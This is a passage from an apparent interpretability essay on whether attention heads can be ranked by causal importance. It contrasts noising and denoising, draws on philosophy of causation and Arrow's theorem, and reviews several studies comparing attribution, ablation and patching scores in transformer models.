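The first head explains why the model gave a name, and the second explains why it gave that particular name. Northcott discusses a similar contrast in politics. The threat of an investment strike might restrict a government to 25 conventional policies out of 30, and a minister then picks one. On Northcott's account, the threat may explain why the policy is conventional rather than radical, while the choice of minister explains why the government adopted this conventional policy rather than another. Neither is more important in general, although Marxists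 and others often argue that structural limits such as the threat matter most.

### Changing the names or changing their order

The corrupted prompt determines the other contrast, the value that a researcher compares the component's clean value with. For indirect object identification, one can build four prompts from the same two names by varying their order and which one repeats:

| Prompt | Right answer | Name that repeats | Its place in the first sentence |
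|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … John gave (clean) | Mary | John | First |
| John and Mary … Mary gave | John | Mary | Second |
| Mary and John … Mary gave | John | Mary | First |
| Mary and John … John gave | Mary | John | Second |

On the clean prompt "John and Mary … John gave", one head might signal only where the repeated name first occurred, and another only which name it is. The usual corruption, "John and Mary … Mary gave", changes both signals, so both heads can score highly. "Mary and John … Mary gave" changes the name but not its place, so the position head keeps its clean value and scores zero. "Mary and John … John gave" changes the place but not the name, so the name head scores zero. The same heads score differently on the same clean prompt because each corruption tests the model's dependence on different information.

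Changing only the order of the names leaves "Mary" as the right answer. The clean and corrupted runs then have about the same logit difference, so there is no gap to divide by, yet the position head can have a large effect. Suppose the model relies only on this head and has a logit difference of 3 on both prompts. If the head takes its corrupted value in the clean run, the model avoids the second name, which is "Mary". The difference falls to −3, so the noising effect is 6. If the head takes its clean value in the corrupted run, the model avoids the first name, which is now "Mary". The difference also falls to −3, so the denoising effect is −6.

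The same signal therefore supports "Mary" on one prompt and opposes it on the other. The two effects would average to zero, the same score as a head that does nothing. This example is idealised, but the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small do send a position signal of this kind.

### Whether causation comes in degrees

The argument so far is that the strength of a cause varies with context. Some philosophers go further and deny that causation has degrees at all. Sartorio's *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees* approaches the question through the ethics of war, where some theorists hold that civilians are not liable to attack because they contribute so little to an unjust war.

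Sartorio's main puzzle, as Demirtas presents it, compares two shootings. In the first, you are among many people whose bullets reach a victim at the same moment, and any one bullet would have been enough, so your shot is sufficient but unnecessary. In the second, a bird slows your bullet and dislodges a boulder, and the victim dies only because both the bullet and the boulder hit, so your shot is necessary but insufficient. Sartorio can't find an answer to which contribution is greater, and concludes that degrees of causation are an illusion. The two cases have the structure of an OR circuit and an AND circuit, respectively. If she is right, there is no fact about whether an attention head with a redundant partner matters more than one with an indispensable partner.

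Demirtas replies that utilitarians and Kantians also disagree about which actions are right, yet hardly anyone concludes that moral rightness is an illusion. This comparison is limited, because noising and denoising can rank two heads differently when both measurements are correct, whereas utilitarians and Kantians think at most one of their theories is correct.

The more persuasive reply is that people need degrees of causation to decide what to do. If bad roads cause more accidents than bad driving, it makes sense to repair the roads first. But Demirtas argues only that one cause can contribute more than another, without defending any particular measure, and rejects the idea that a cause has the same amount of influence in every context. One can therefore accept degrees of causation without accepting a single ranking of heads.

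Kaiserman (2016), in *Causal Contribution*, takes a position between the two, arguing that causation has no degrees but that causes can contribute to an effect to different extents. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, explain the distinction with two people who surround a tree. It makes no sense to say that Alice surrounded the tree more than Bob did, since neither surrounded it alone, but Alice may have contributed more to surrounding it. Likewise, the heads in a circuit would cause the answer together, and a researcher could rank only their contributions.

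Baron and colleagues class Kaiserman's measure with those based on how close a cause comes to being sufficient, and Northcott's with those based on how close it comes to being necessary. The two kinds can rank the causes of a forest fire differently. Oxygen comes closer to being necessary, because no fire could have started without it, while a careless smoker might have started one without lightning. Lightning comes closer to being sufficient, because it made a fire very likely, while oxygen is always present and fires are rare. For heads, the first kind of measure would favour a ranking by denoising and the second a ranking by noising, so people can agree that contributions have degrees and still disagree about how to rank them.

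Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees propose a measure based on shares. As Northcott describes it, the strength of a cause is roughly the proportion of possible routes to the effect that include it. If a model can produce "Mary" with heads A and B or with heads A and C, head A is on both routes and ranks first. Northcott has several objections, and most of them apply to heads:

- The measure assumes a fixed pie of credit, which is wrong for causes that interact.
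- It covers only effects that either occur or do not, so it cannot score a logit difference without a threshold.
- It is unclear how to apply it to causes on the same chain, such as the S-inhibition heads and the name movers.
- It does not give the result of an intervention, which is what someone who edits a model needs to know.

Baron and colleagues question whether any of these measures should count as a degree of causation. In the case of their own paper, one author might have had the idea without which it would not exist, another might have put in the most hours on replaceable work, and a third might have written most of the words. To say who contributed more, we would first need to know which kind of contribution is meant. They list at least seven graded quantities that philosophers have identified with degrees of causation, including closeness in time and the amount of energy transferred.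 Each is real and useful, and they propose using each one directly without calling it the degree of causation.

Interpretability researchers could easily adopt this proposal. They would report that corrupting a head in the clean run lowers the logit difference by 2, instead of reporting that the head has an importance of 2. This would preserve all the evidence, and readers wouldn't expect a denoising experiment to produce the same number.

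The objection from Baron and colleagues also applies only to particular events. They find it plausible that smoking is a stronger cause of heart disease than obesity in the UK population. A claim that one head has a larger average noising effect than another over a given set of prompts is similar, so their objection leaves room for some rankings. But a ranking by average effect may not hold for individual prompts. If head A's effect is 3 logits larger than head B's on 40% of prompts and 1 logit smaller on the other 60%, A has the larger average effect even though B has the larger effect on most prompts.

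### Combining rankings into one

Someone might accept all these measures and try to combine them into an overall ranking. Baron and colleagues argue that this is impossible, using a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about voting. They treat each measure as a voter that ranks the causes. When there are at least three causes, no rule for combining the rankings can satisfy four conditions:

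- It works for every possible set of rankings.
- If every ranking places A above B, so does the combined one.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the rankings place A and B, and not on any third cause.
- No single ranking always decides the result.

Averaging the ranks, a common method, violates the third condition because the order of two heads can depend on which other heads are scored. Suppose noising and direct logit attribution both rank four heads in the order A, B, C, D, while denoising ranks them B, C, D, A. Head A has an average rank of 2 and head B has 1.67, so B comes first. If only A and B are scored, their average ranks are 1.33 and 1.67, so A comes first.

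The argument is weaker for scores that have a common unit. Arrow's theorem concerns rules that use only the order of the options, but noising and denoising effects are both amounts of logit difference. Adding them gives a complete ranking and meets all four conditions. Counting the noising effect twice before adding also meets them, but can give a different ranking. If head A has effects of 1 and 0.3 and head B has 0.6 and 0.8, the plain sums are 1.3 and 1.4, which puts B first. With double weight on noising, they are 2.3 and 2, which puts A first. The difficulty for heads is that too many rules meet the conditions, which give no reason to prefer one of them.

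### What a ranking has to specify

A ranking can be useful even if it is not the only one possible. In *Degrees of Token Causality*, Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026) argue that scientists often have too many causes to choose from. A well-known map of the causes of obesity has 108 factors and about 300 links, and listing them all would not show anyone where to intervene. In a study they cite, which covered 16 domains, people made better choices when shown only the cause most likely to produce a given outcome than when shown a complex causal model. With the most complex models, people did no better than with no information.

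GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so a researcher also needs a shortlist. That study was about people making decisions, and researchers who analyse circuits may cope better with complexity, but the main point from Illari and colleagues does not depend on that study. One of their examples is a method that measures how much a meal or exercise affects the probability, timing and severity of low blood sugar. The three measures may pick out different causes, and a person with diabetes can choose the one that suits their aim. But they have to know which measure they are looking at, and so does anyone who uses a ranking of components.

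Lin and Liu want interpretability papers to disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. For a ranking, a reader needs at least five details:

- the outcome, including the wrong answer that the researcher subtracts
- the contrast, meaning the value that replaces the component's own
- the background, and whether later components can respond to the change
- the prompts, and how the researcher averaged over them
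- the size of the components, such as neurons, heads or layers

Effects measured on components of one size do not determine the effects on components of another. If two heads in the same layer can each do the same job, each has a noising effect of zero, but corrupting the whole layer may remove the behaviour. The layer would then rank first among layers while its heads ranked last among heads. Northcott makes a similar point about political participation. More education might make an individual more likely to participate even if, beyond some threshold, a higher rate of education in the population no longer raised its rate of participation.

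### Stable rankings

The strongest reply to the case against a single ranking is that a cause's strength can vary across contexts without changing its rank. In Northcott's table, college matters more to white people than to Black people, but it might matter more than some other factor to both groups. Similarly, one attention head could have a larger effect than another in every context a researcher cares about.

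For two backgrounds, we can work out exactly what this requires. A head's noising effect equals its denoising effect plus its interaction, so for heads A and B

A's lead in noising = A's lead in denoising + (A's interaction − B's interaction)

Suppose A and B have denoising effects of 2 and 1.2, so A leads by 0.8. Adding interactions of −0.5 for A and 0.1 for B gives noising effects of 1.5 and 1.3, and A still leads. If B's interaction is 0.5 instead, its noising effect is 1.7 and the order reverses. Even with large interactions, A stays ahead as long as B's interaction exceeds A's by less than 0.8.

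The same applies to other changes of context. With two backgrounds, three corrupted prompts and two wrong answers, A has to lead B in all 12 comparisons. The researcher should choose these contexts before seeing the scores, since almost any ranking will look stable if the researcher drops the contexts where it fails. The leads also have to be large enough that a new sample of prompts would be unlikely to reverse them.

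When some pairs of heads fail this test, researchers can still rank the pairs that pass. Suppose heads P, Q and R have noising effects of 1.8, 0.9 and 0.3, and denoising effects of 1.2, 0.4 and 1. P has the largest effect on both measures, but Q has a larger noising effect than R and a smaller denoising effect, so the researcher ranks P first and leaves Q and R unranked relative to each other. Baron and colleagues regard an incomplete order like this as the most natural response to Arrow's theorem, but think it cannot serve as a degree of causation, because allocating responsibility requires a complete ranking. Interpretability researchers rarely have to allocate responsibility, and one who is choosing a single head to study first needs to know only that P ranks highest.

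## Whether the rankings agree in trained models

Whether one head scores higher than another in every background depends on the network, so it has to be measured. Several 2026 studies scored the same components of a trained model in more than one way. The resulting rankings range from agreeing almost perfectly to putting different components first, partly because the studies compared different kinds of scores.

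### An approximation and its target

*Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the closest agreement. The study tested Llama-3.1-70B, a language model with 5,120 attention heads, on abstract patterns. After three solved examples with other words, the model might see "hat hat hat pen hat hat hat" and have to answer "pen". The corrupted prompts had random words in the first part of each sequence, which destroyed the pattern. A head's score was its denoising effect, measured as the average rise in the probability of the right answer when the head took its average clean value in the corrupted run.

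Measuring it exactly requires a separate run for every head. A cheaper method, attribution patching, estimates the effects of all heads at once from a gradient:

estimated effect = (clean value − corrupted value) · (gradient of the output with respect to the head's value)

The gradient describes how the output responds to very small changes, so the estimate is exact only if the response stays linear all the way to the clean value. Pinier and colleagues compared the estimates with the exact effects:

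| Measure of agreement | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation between the effects (Pearson) | 0.983 |
| Correlation between the ranks (Spearman) | 0.60 |
| Overlap between the top 20 heads | 95% |
| Overlap between the top 50 heads | 90% |
| Overlap between the top 150 heads | 91% |

The first two results are compatible because most heads have almost no effect on any one task. The few heads with large effects dominate the Pearson correlation. The Spearman correlation uses only the ranks, so a head that moves from 3,000th to 4,000th place counts as much as one that falls from 1st to 1,001st. Among thousands of heads with effects near zero, a tiny error can move a head past hundreds of others.

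Agreement about the top-ranked heads hardly affects the rank correlation. If the two methods ordered the top 150 heads identically and the other 4,970 at random, the Spearman correlation would be only about 0.09. The actual correlation is 0.60, so the methods also broadly agree about the remaining heads, though not closely enough to rely on their exact order.

These results do not show that noising and denoising agree, because attribution patching approximates the score it was compared with, using the same background, replacement value and output. But they do give a baseline for judging agreement. If two estimates of one quantity can have a rank correlation of 0.60, the same correlation between noising and denoising would not prove that they measure different things.

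Two approximations can disagree even more. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used EAP-IG and RelP to score the attention heads and MLP layers of five models on six tasks. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input. RelP replaces the gradient with a signal that divides the output's score among components layer by layer. On the same example, the two sets of scores had an average rank correlation of 0.36.

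Li and Subramani also compared the circuits the methods produced, dividing the number of components in both circuits by the number in either. Circuits that different methods produced for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, so two circuits of equal size would share about 37% of their components. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The choice of method therefore changed the circuit more than the choice of task did.

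### From restoration to removal

Pinier and colleagues also tested whether denoising scores predict the damage from removing heads. In 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, they zeroed heads, starting with the highest-scoring, and compared the damage with that from zeroing the same number of random heads. They used attribution patching to estimate the scores in most of the models. The difference was largest when 12.5% of heads had been removed. At that point, removing heads by score lowered accuracy by an average of 42.6 percentage points more than random removal did. When heads were ranked by how closely their activity resembled human brain recordings, the difference was at most 12.8 points.

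In Llama-3.1-70B, zeroing the top 125 heads, or 2.4% of the total, reduced accuracy from 71.5% to below 25%, the level expected from guessing among four options. The heads that restore the answer in a corrupted run are therefore, as a group, necessary for the intact model's accuracy. The random heads used for comparison were not matched to the ranked heads by layer, so depth may explain some of the difference. The test also provides little evidence about the order within the group, because zeroing the same 125 heads in a different order would reduce accuracy by the same amount.

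### Attribution, ablation and patching for sets of heads

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) compared three scores in Pythia-410M, a language model with 384 heads. Each prompt contained 200 symbols, some B and the rest C. They recorded the difference between the logits of two answer words, "various" and "successful", neither of which was correct. The behaviour to explain was the change in this difference when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150.

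For each of four ways of ordering the symbols, they sampled 500 sets of heads and compared the sum of the heads' direct logit attributions with the effect of intervening on the whole set. Depending on the ordering, the Pearson correlation was between 0.841 and 0.923 for zero ablation, and between 0.755 and 0.884 for patching in average values from prompts with the other number of Bs.

Li and colleagues also prove when the scores should agree. If *F* is the total attribution of a set, then

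|ablation effect − *F*| ≤ ε

|patching effect − *F*| ≤ ε

where ε limits how much the final rescaling and the later components change the result. With a small ε, all three scores are nearly equal. The experiment favoured a small ε because the researchers intervened only at the last token, where no other position can read what a head writes.

Measures can correlate strongly across sets of heads and still rank individual heads differently. When all the Bs came first, zeroing a single head removed 91% of the effect. Sets containing that head would score high on every measure and most other sets would score low, so the measures would correlate strongly even if they ordered the other 383 heads at random. Li and colleagues also caution that the correlations do not guarantee a correct ranking.

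The patching experiments also allow a direct comparison of noising and denoising. If the prompts with 150 Bs are clean and those with 50 are corrupted, patching low-count values into high-count prompts is noising, and the reverse is denoising. Li and colleagues report how closely each patch reproduced the full change in the logit difference, where 1 is a perfect match. The noising column below is calculated from their average for both directions and their figure for denoising.

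| Order of the symbols | Heads in the selected set | Share removed by zeroing | Match, noising | Match, denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 1 | 0.906 | 0.950 | 0.998 |
| Cs first | 12 | 0.655 | 0.753 | 0.765 |
| Alternating where possible | 3 | 0.916 | 0.891 | 0.937 |
| Random | about 7 | 0.866 | 0.833 | 0.813 |

The two directions never differ by more than 0.05, which suggests that these sets interact little with the rest of the network. However, the researchers chose the sets partly for a high average match in both directions, which favours sets on which the directions agree. The match also falls whether a patch has too little effect or too much, so the effects themselves could differ by more than the table suggests.

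### Necessity and sufficiency during training

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, tracked two scores through the training of Pythia-1B and ten versions of Pythia-410M. The task was to choose the right verb form after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". Their necessity score is the share of the preference for the right form that disappears when they set a component to its average value. To measure sufficiency, they replace the component's value with its value from the same sentence with the subject switched between singular and plural. The score is the resulting change in preference as a share of the difference in preference between the two sentences.

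In the fully trained Pythia-1B, head 13.7 had a necessity of 67% and a sufficiency of 68%. A circuit of this head and 18 neurons had a necessity of 78% and a sufficiency of 83%. The two measures agree closely, but both tests change a component in an otherwise normal run, so both are noising tests as the term is used here. They differ only in the replacement value.

The agreement does show that the output responds almost linearly to head 13.7. The preference for the right form started at 3.48. It fell by 2.33 to 1.15 when the head took its average value, and by a further 2.40 to −1.25 when the head took its value from the other sentence. If the average is about halfway between the singular and plural values, as expected with balanced sentences, two roughly equal steps in the head's value lowered the preference by nearly equal amounts.

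The result cannot rule out an interaction with the background. The average preferences on the two versions of the sentences were exactly opposite, 3.48 and −3.48, which suggests that every pair appeared in both orders. Average noising and denoising effects are equal in such a dataset, regardless of how the network works.

The ranking of heads changed during training even though the behaviour hardly did. Pythia-1B chose correctly on 99.0% of sentence pairs by step 2,000 of 143,000, and on 94.8% at the end. At first, heads 15.7 and 15.2 carried almost all the information about the subject. By step 18,000, head 13.7 had become the most important, and it remained so. None of the models had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training.

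Necessity and sufficiency also rose together as the circuit became more concentrated. Yao and colleagues added 1,024 neurons to the relevant heads, then measured how much each score improved and what share of that improvement came from the 16 highest-ranked neurons. At step 2,000, those 16 accounted for 12% of the improvement in necessity and 18% of the improvement in sufficiency. By the end of training, the shares were 52% and 65%.

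### Different heads in first place

Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, found that the rankings clearly disagree in TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. The model has 18 layers, each with three heads that move information between columns. The first task was to predict *a* × *b* + *c* from three random numbers. The researchers ablated each head on normal inputs, and also restored its clean value in runs with shifted inputs. The table gives the layer where each head had its largest effect, and the size of that effect in standard deviations.

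| Head | Largest effect by ablation | Largest effect by patching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Layer 13 (0.015) | Layer 13 (0.228) |
| 1 | Layer 12 (0.016) | Layer 12 (0.196) |
| 2 | Layer 0 (0.076) | Layer 6 (0.228) |

Ablation and patching rank different heads first. Gupta and colleagues describe Head 2 as most necessary in one layer and most restorable in another, but Head 2 in layer 0 and Head 2 in layer 6 are different components with separate weights. The "2" only labels one of the three positions in each layer. Ablation also ranks one head clearly first, while patching gives a tie between two.

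Sampling error is unlikely to explain which component ranked first under ablation, because that component's effect barely changed between 64 samples (0.078) and 512 (0.076). Denoising's bias towards late components is a more plausible explanation, since it would favour layer 6 over layer 0.

The second task, predicting the square of the sum of 50 numbers, gives better evidence that the background matters. Restoring Head 1 in layer 17 moved the prediction away from its clean value by 25.5% of the gap, and restoring Head 2 in layer 13 moved it away by 18.5%. In both cases, restoring a head's clean value made the output worse while the rest of the network was still processing corrupted inputs. Both tasks are synthetic, and Gupta and colleagues do not claim that the pattern holds for TabPFN in general.

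### Which ranking predicts which effect

Rankings can also be judged by how well they predict the effects of larger interventions. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared rankings of attention heads on five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which gives fifteen model-task pairs. They took the highest-ranked heads as a circuit and varied its size. Besides faithfulness, they measured two other properties:

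removal effect = (behaviour lost when the circuit is corrupted) / (behaviour lost when all heads are corrupted)

task specificity = (removal effect, up to a maximum of 1) − (average removal effect on other tasks, counting negative effects as 0)

The removal effect of a set of heads is the effect of noising all of them together. Faithfulness is the corresponding denoising effect, and it equals 1 minus the removal effect of all the other heads. A circuit that contains only one of two redundant heads can therefore be perfectly faithful even though removing it has no effect.

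One ranking came from Matryoshka Attribution, which learns which heads to keep when it corrupts everything else. The researchers' own method learns which heads do the most damage when corrupted, and they chose one default configuration of it per model. Matryoshka Attribution beat this default on faithfulness in eight of the fifteen pairs, but the default had the higher removal effect in twelve and the higher task specificity in thirteen. If the methods were equally good and the pairs independent, a given method would win at least eight pairs half the time, but at least twelve only 2% of the time. The pairs share models and tasks, so the true odds are less extreme.

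The averages over all fifteen pairs include two simpler rankings:

| Ranking | Faithfulness | Removal effect | Task specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| The researchers' default | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Noising effect of each head alone | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| The same effect, ignoring its sign | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.40 |

Each method compares best with the other on the kind of intervention it was trained on. But the single-head noising effect, which involves no training on sets, does almost as well as the researchers' default on all three tests and matches Matryoshka Attribution on faithfulness. So on average, ranking by noising also finds circuits that can sustain the behaviour, and the two goals conflict less in these models than AND and OR circuits would allow.

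Ranking heads by the size of their effect, ignoring its sign, places those that work against the right answer near the top, which lowers all three averages.

The comparison favours the researchers' method because they chose its default configurations based on scores on the same five tasks and introduced the measure of task specificity. They also ran a single, untuned version on a public benchmark with twelve model-task pairs. This version again had a better overall removal effect and task specificity than Matryoshka Attribution, but Matryoshka Attribution did better on faithfulness by the researchers' preferred summary.

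### How a summary can reverse the verdict

A ranking gives a circuit of every size, so its faithfulness is a curve over circuit size. To compare two rankings, researchers usually reduce each curve to one number. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show how much this reduction matters with two curves for subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. Very small circuits from one ranking recover much of the behaviour, while circuits from the other recover none of it until they contain about 1% of the components, and then overshoot the full model.

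| Summary | Early recovery | Late recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| Closeness to the full model | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Average over sizes on a logarithmic scale | 0.76 | 0.59 |

The first two summaries favour late recovery, and the last strongly favours early recovery. On a linear scale, circuits with less than 1% of the components make up a hundredth of the range, so failing there barely affects the score. On a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 100%, they make up a third of the range.

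The summaries also differ in how they treat overshooting, where a circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. Overshooting raises the area under the curve, worsens the score for closeness to the full model, and does not count in the logarithmic average, which caps every value at 1. On the public benchmark, Matryoshka Attribution had the larger area under the faithfulness curve, mostly because of overshooting. Measured by closeness to the full model, its total over the twelve pairs was 1.0, against 9.1 for the researchers' method.

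Vaidyanathan and colleagues introduced the logarithmic average because it suits the search for a small circuit. Closeness to the full model is a better summary for finding a circuit that reproduces the model's output. A claim that one ranking is more faithful than another is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which summary was used.

### Stability across inputs and specificity to a task

Two rankings could agree completely and still be of little use if the order changed from one prompt to the next, or if the same components came first for every task. Li and Subramani tested for both. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the top 10% of components as that example's circuit. They then defined the task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of the example circuits.

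For attention heads and MLP layers, the task's circuit was stable, covering a median of 88.6% of an example's circuit with EAP-IG and 78.4% with RelP. For individual neurons, it covered a median of only 3.9% with EAP-IG and 4.5% with RelP. Even so, zeroing the few recurring neurons clearly hurt performance on most tasks.

Specificity showed the opposite pattern. Li and Subramani compared the accuracy lost on a task when they zeroed its own circuit with the average loss when they zeroed the circuits of the other five tasks. When the circuits consisted of heads and MLP layers, zeroing the task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more under EAP-IG and 5.4 points more under RelP. When they consisted of neurons, it lowered accuracy far more than zeroing the other circuits did.

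The coarse circuits were stable partly because they consisted largely of the same MLP layers. In the two versions of Gemma 2 2B, over 90% of the components in the EAP-IG circuits were MLP layers. The model has only 26 MLP layers among its 234 components, so at that share, a circuit made of the top 10% (about 23 components) must include most of them whatever the task. A ranking that reliably puts these layers first may show which parts the model generally needs without showing how the model does the particular task.

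A method can also achieve a high removal effect by choosing heads that matter to many tasks. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that EAP-IG with signed scores matched the best methods on removal effect for four of the five tasks in Qwen3-1.7B. But its task specificity was negative on three tasks, meaning that corrupting the chosen heads damaged the other tasks more, on average, than the intended one. The same heads repeatedly ranked near the top for different tasks.

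Stability also depends on how the inputs change. The circuit that Yao and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement had a necessity of 73% and a sufficiency of 82% on sentences from Wikipedia, close to its scores on the artificial sentences used to find it. But it failed on sentences with an added adverb, such as "The guard near the doctors often".

Li and colleagues tested sets of eight heads in Pythia-410M, each selected for one ordering of the symbols, on the other orderings. The match ranged from −0.84 to 0.89, where a negative value means that the patch moved the output further from its target. Changing the two answer words had a similar effect. Across 1,024 combinations of answer pairs and orderings, sets selected for "various" and "successful" met the researchers' thresholds for both removal and recovery in only 6% of cases.

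Some of the influence carried over to ordinary language. Li and colleagues gave the model 16 short reports and asked whether more of them supported one state than another, such as an item being open rather than closed. Zeroing eight heads selected using only symbols lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. Zeroing eight heads selected using the reports lowered it by 15.2 points, and zeroing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8.

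### Interaction, noise or different interventions

Two rankings can agree poorly because their scores come from different interventions, as when one test zeroes a head and another gives it a corrupted value. One score may also be an approximation, as in the comparisons of gradient methods, or the scores may be noisy because they come from a limited number of prompts. Any disagreement that these causes don't explain comes from interaction with the background.

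Noise limits how well any two scores can agree. If a score's reliability is the correlation between its values on two independent samples of prompts, then

highest expected correlation between two scores = √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

This formula is for Pearson correlations but is a reasonable guide for rank correlations. If both scores have a reliability of 0.7, they should correlate at only about 0.7 even if they measure the same thing. A correlation of 0.65 would then be weak evidence of a real difference, while a correlation of 0.2 would be strong evidence.

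Only some of the studies can isolate interaction. Pinier and colleagues' rank correlation of 0.60 reflects approximation error and possibly noise, since both methods estimate the same effect. In Pythia-1B, the scores agree even though the replacement values differ. The TabPFN result involves different backgrounds, but differences in the replacement values could also contribute. The clearest case of interaction is head 9.9 in GPT-2 small, where both tests used the same prompts and pair of values.

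An experiment on networks with known mechanisms could show how much of the disagreement across a whole ranking comes from interaction, which researchers cannot tell from a single head. In a transformer compiled from a program, they know what every head does and can calculate its correct noising and denoising effects in advance. Most existing compiled networks have almost no interactions, so researchers would have to add them.

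For example, each network could have twenty heads in ten pairs, with each pair contributing a different amount to the answer. In the first network, all the heads would contribute additively. In each later network, more of the pairs would be AND or OR circuits, and in some pairs the second head would write its signal only when the first one fails. The researchers would rank the heads by noising and by denoising, using separate samples of prompts for the two scores. If they used the same prompts, an additive network would give identical scores on every prompt, which would hide the sampling noise.

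Each possible cause predicts a different result:

| Cause of the disagreement | With many more prompts | With the same pair of values in both tests | In the additive network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Disappears | Remains | Remains |
| Different replacement values | Remains | Disappears | Remains |
| Interaction | Remains | Remains | Disappears |

The researchers could also estimate each effect from gradients and compare the estimates with the exact effects, which would show how much disagreement comes from approximation. They could also plot the rank correlation between noising and denoising against the proportion of interacting pairs to see how much interaction it takes to reorder the heads.

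Researchers can't switch off the interactions in a trained model, but they can still make the other two changes. They could score all the heads of GPT-2 small in both backgrounds with the same pair of values, then increase the number of prompts until each ranking is reliable. Any remaining disagreement would be due to interaction. It would matter little to someone looking for the most important heads if it were mostly among heads with effects near zero, but if it were among the top 20, noising and denoising would lead them to study different heads.
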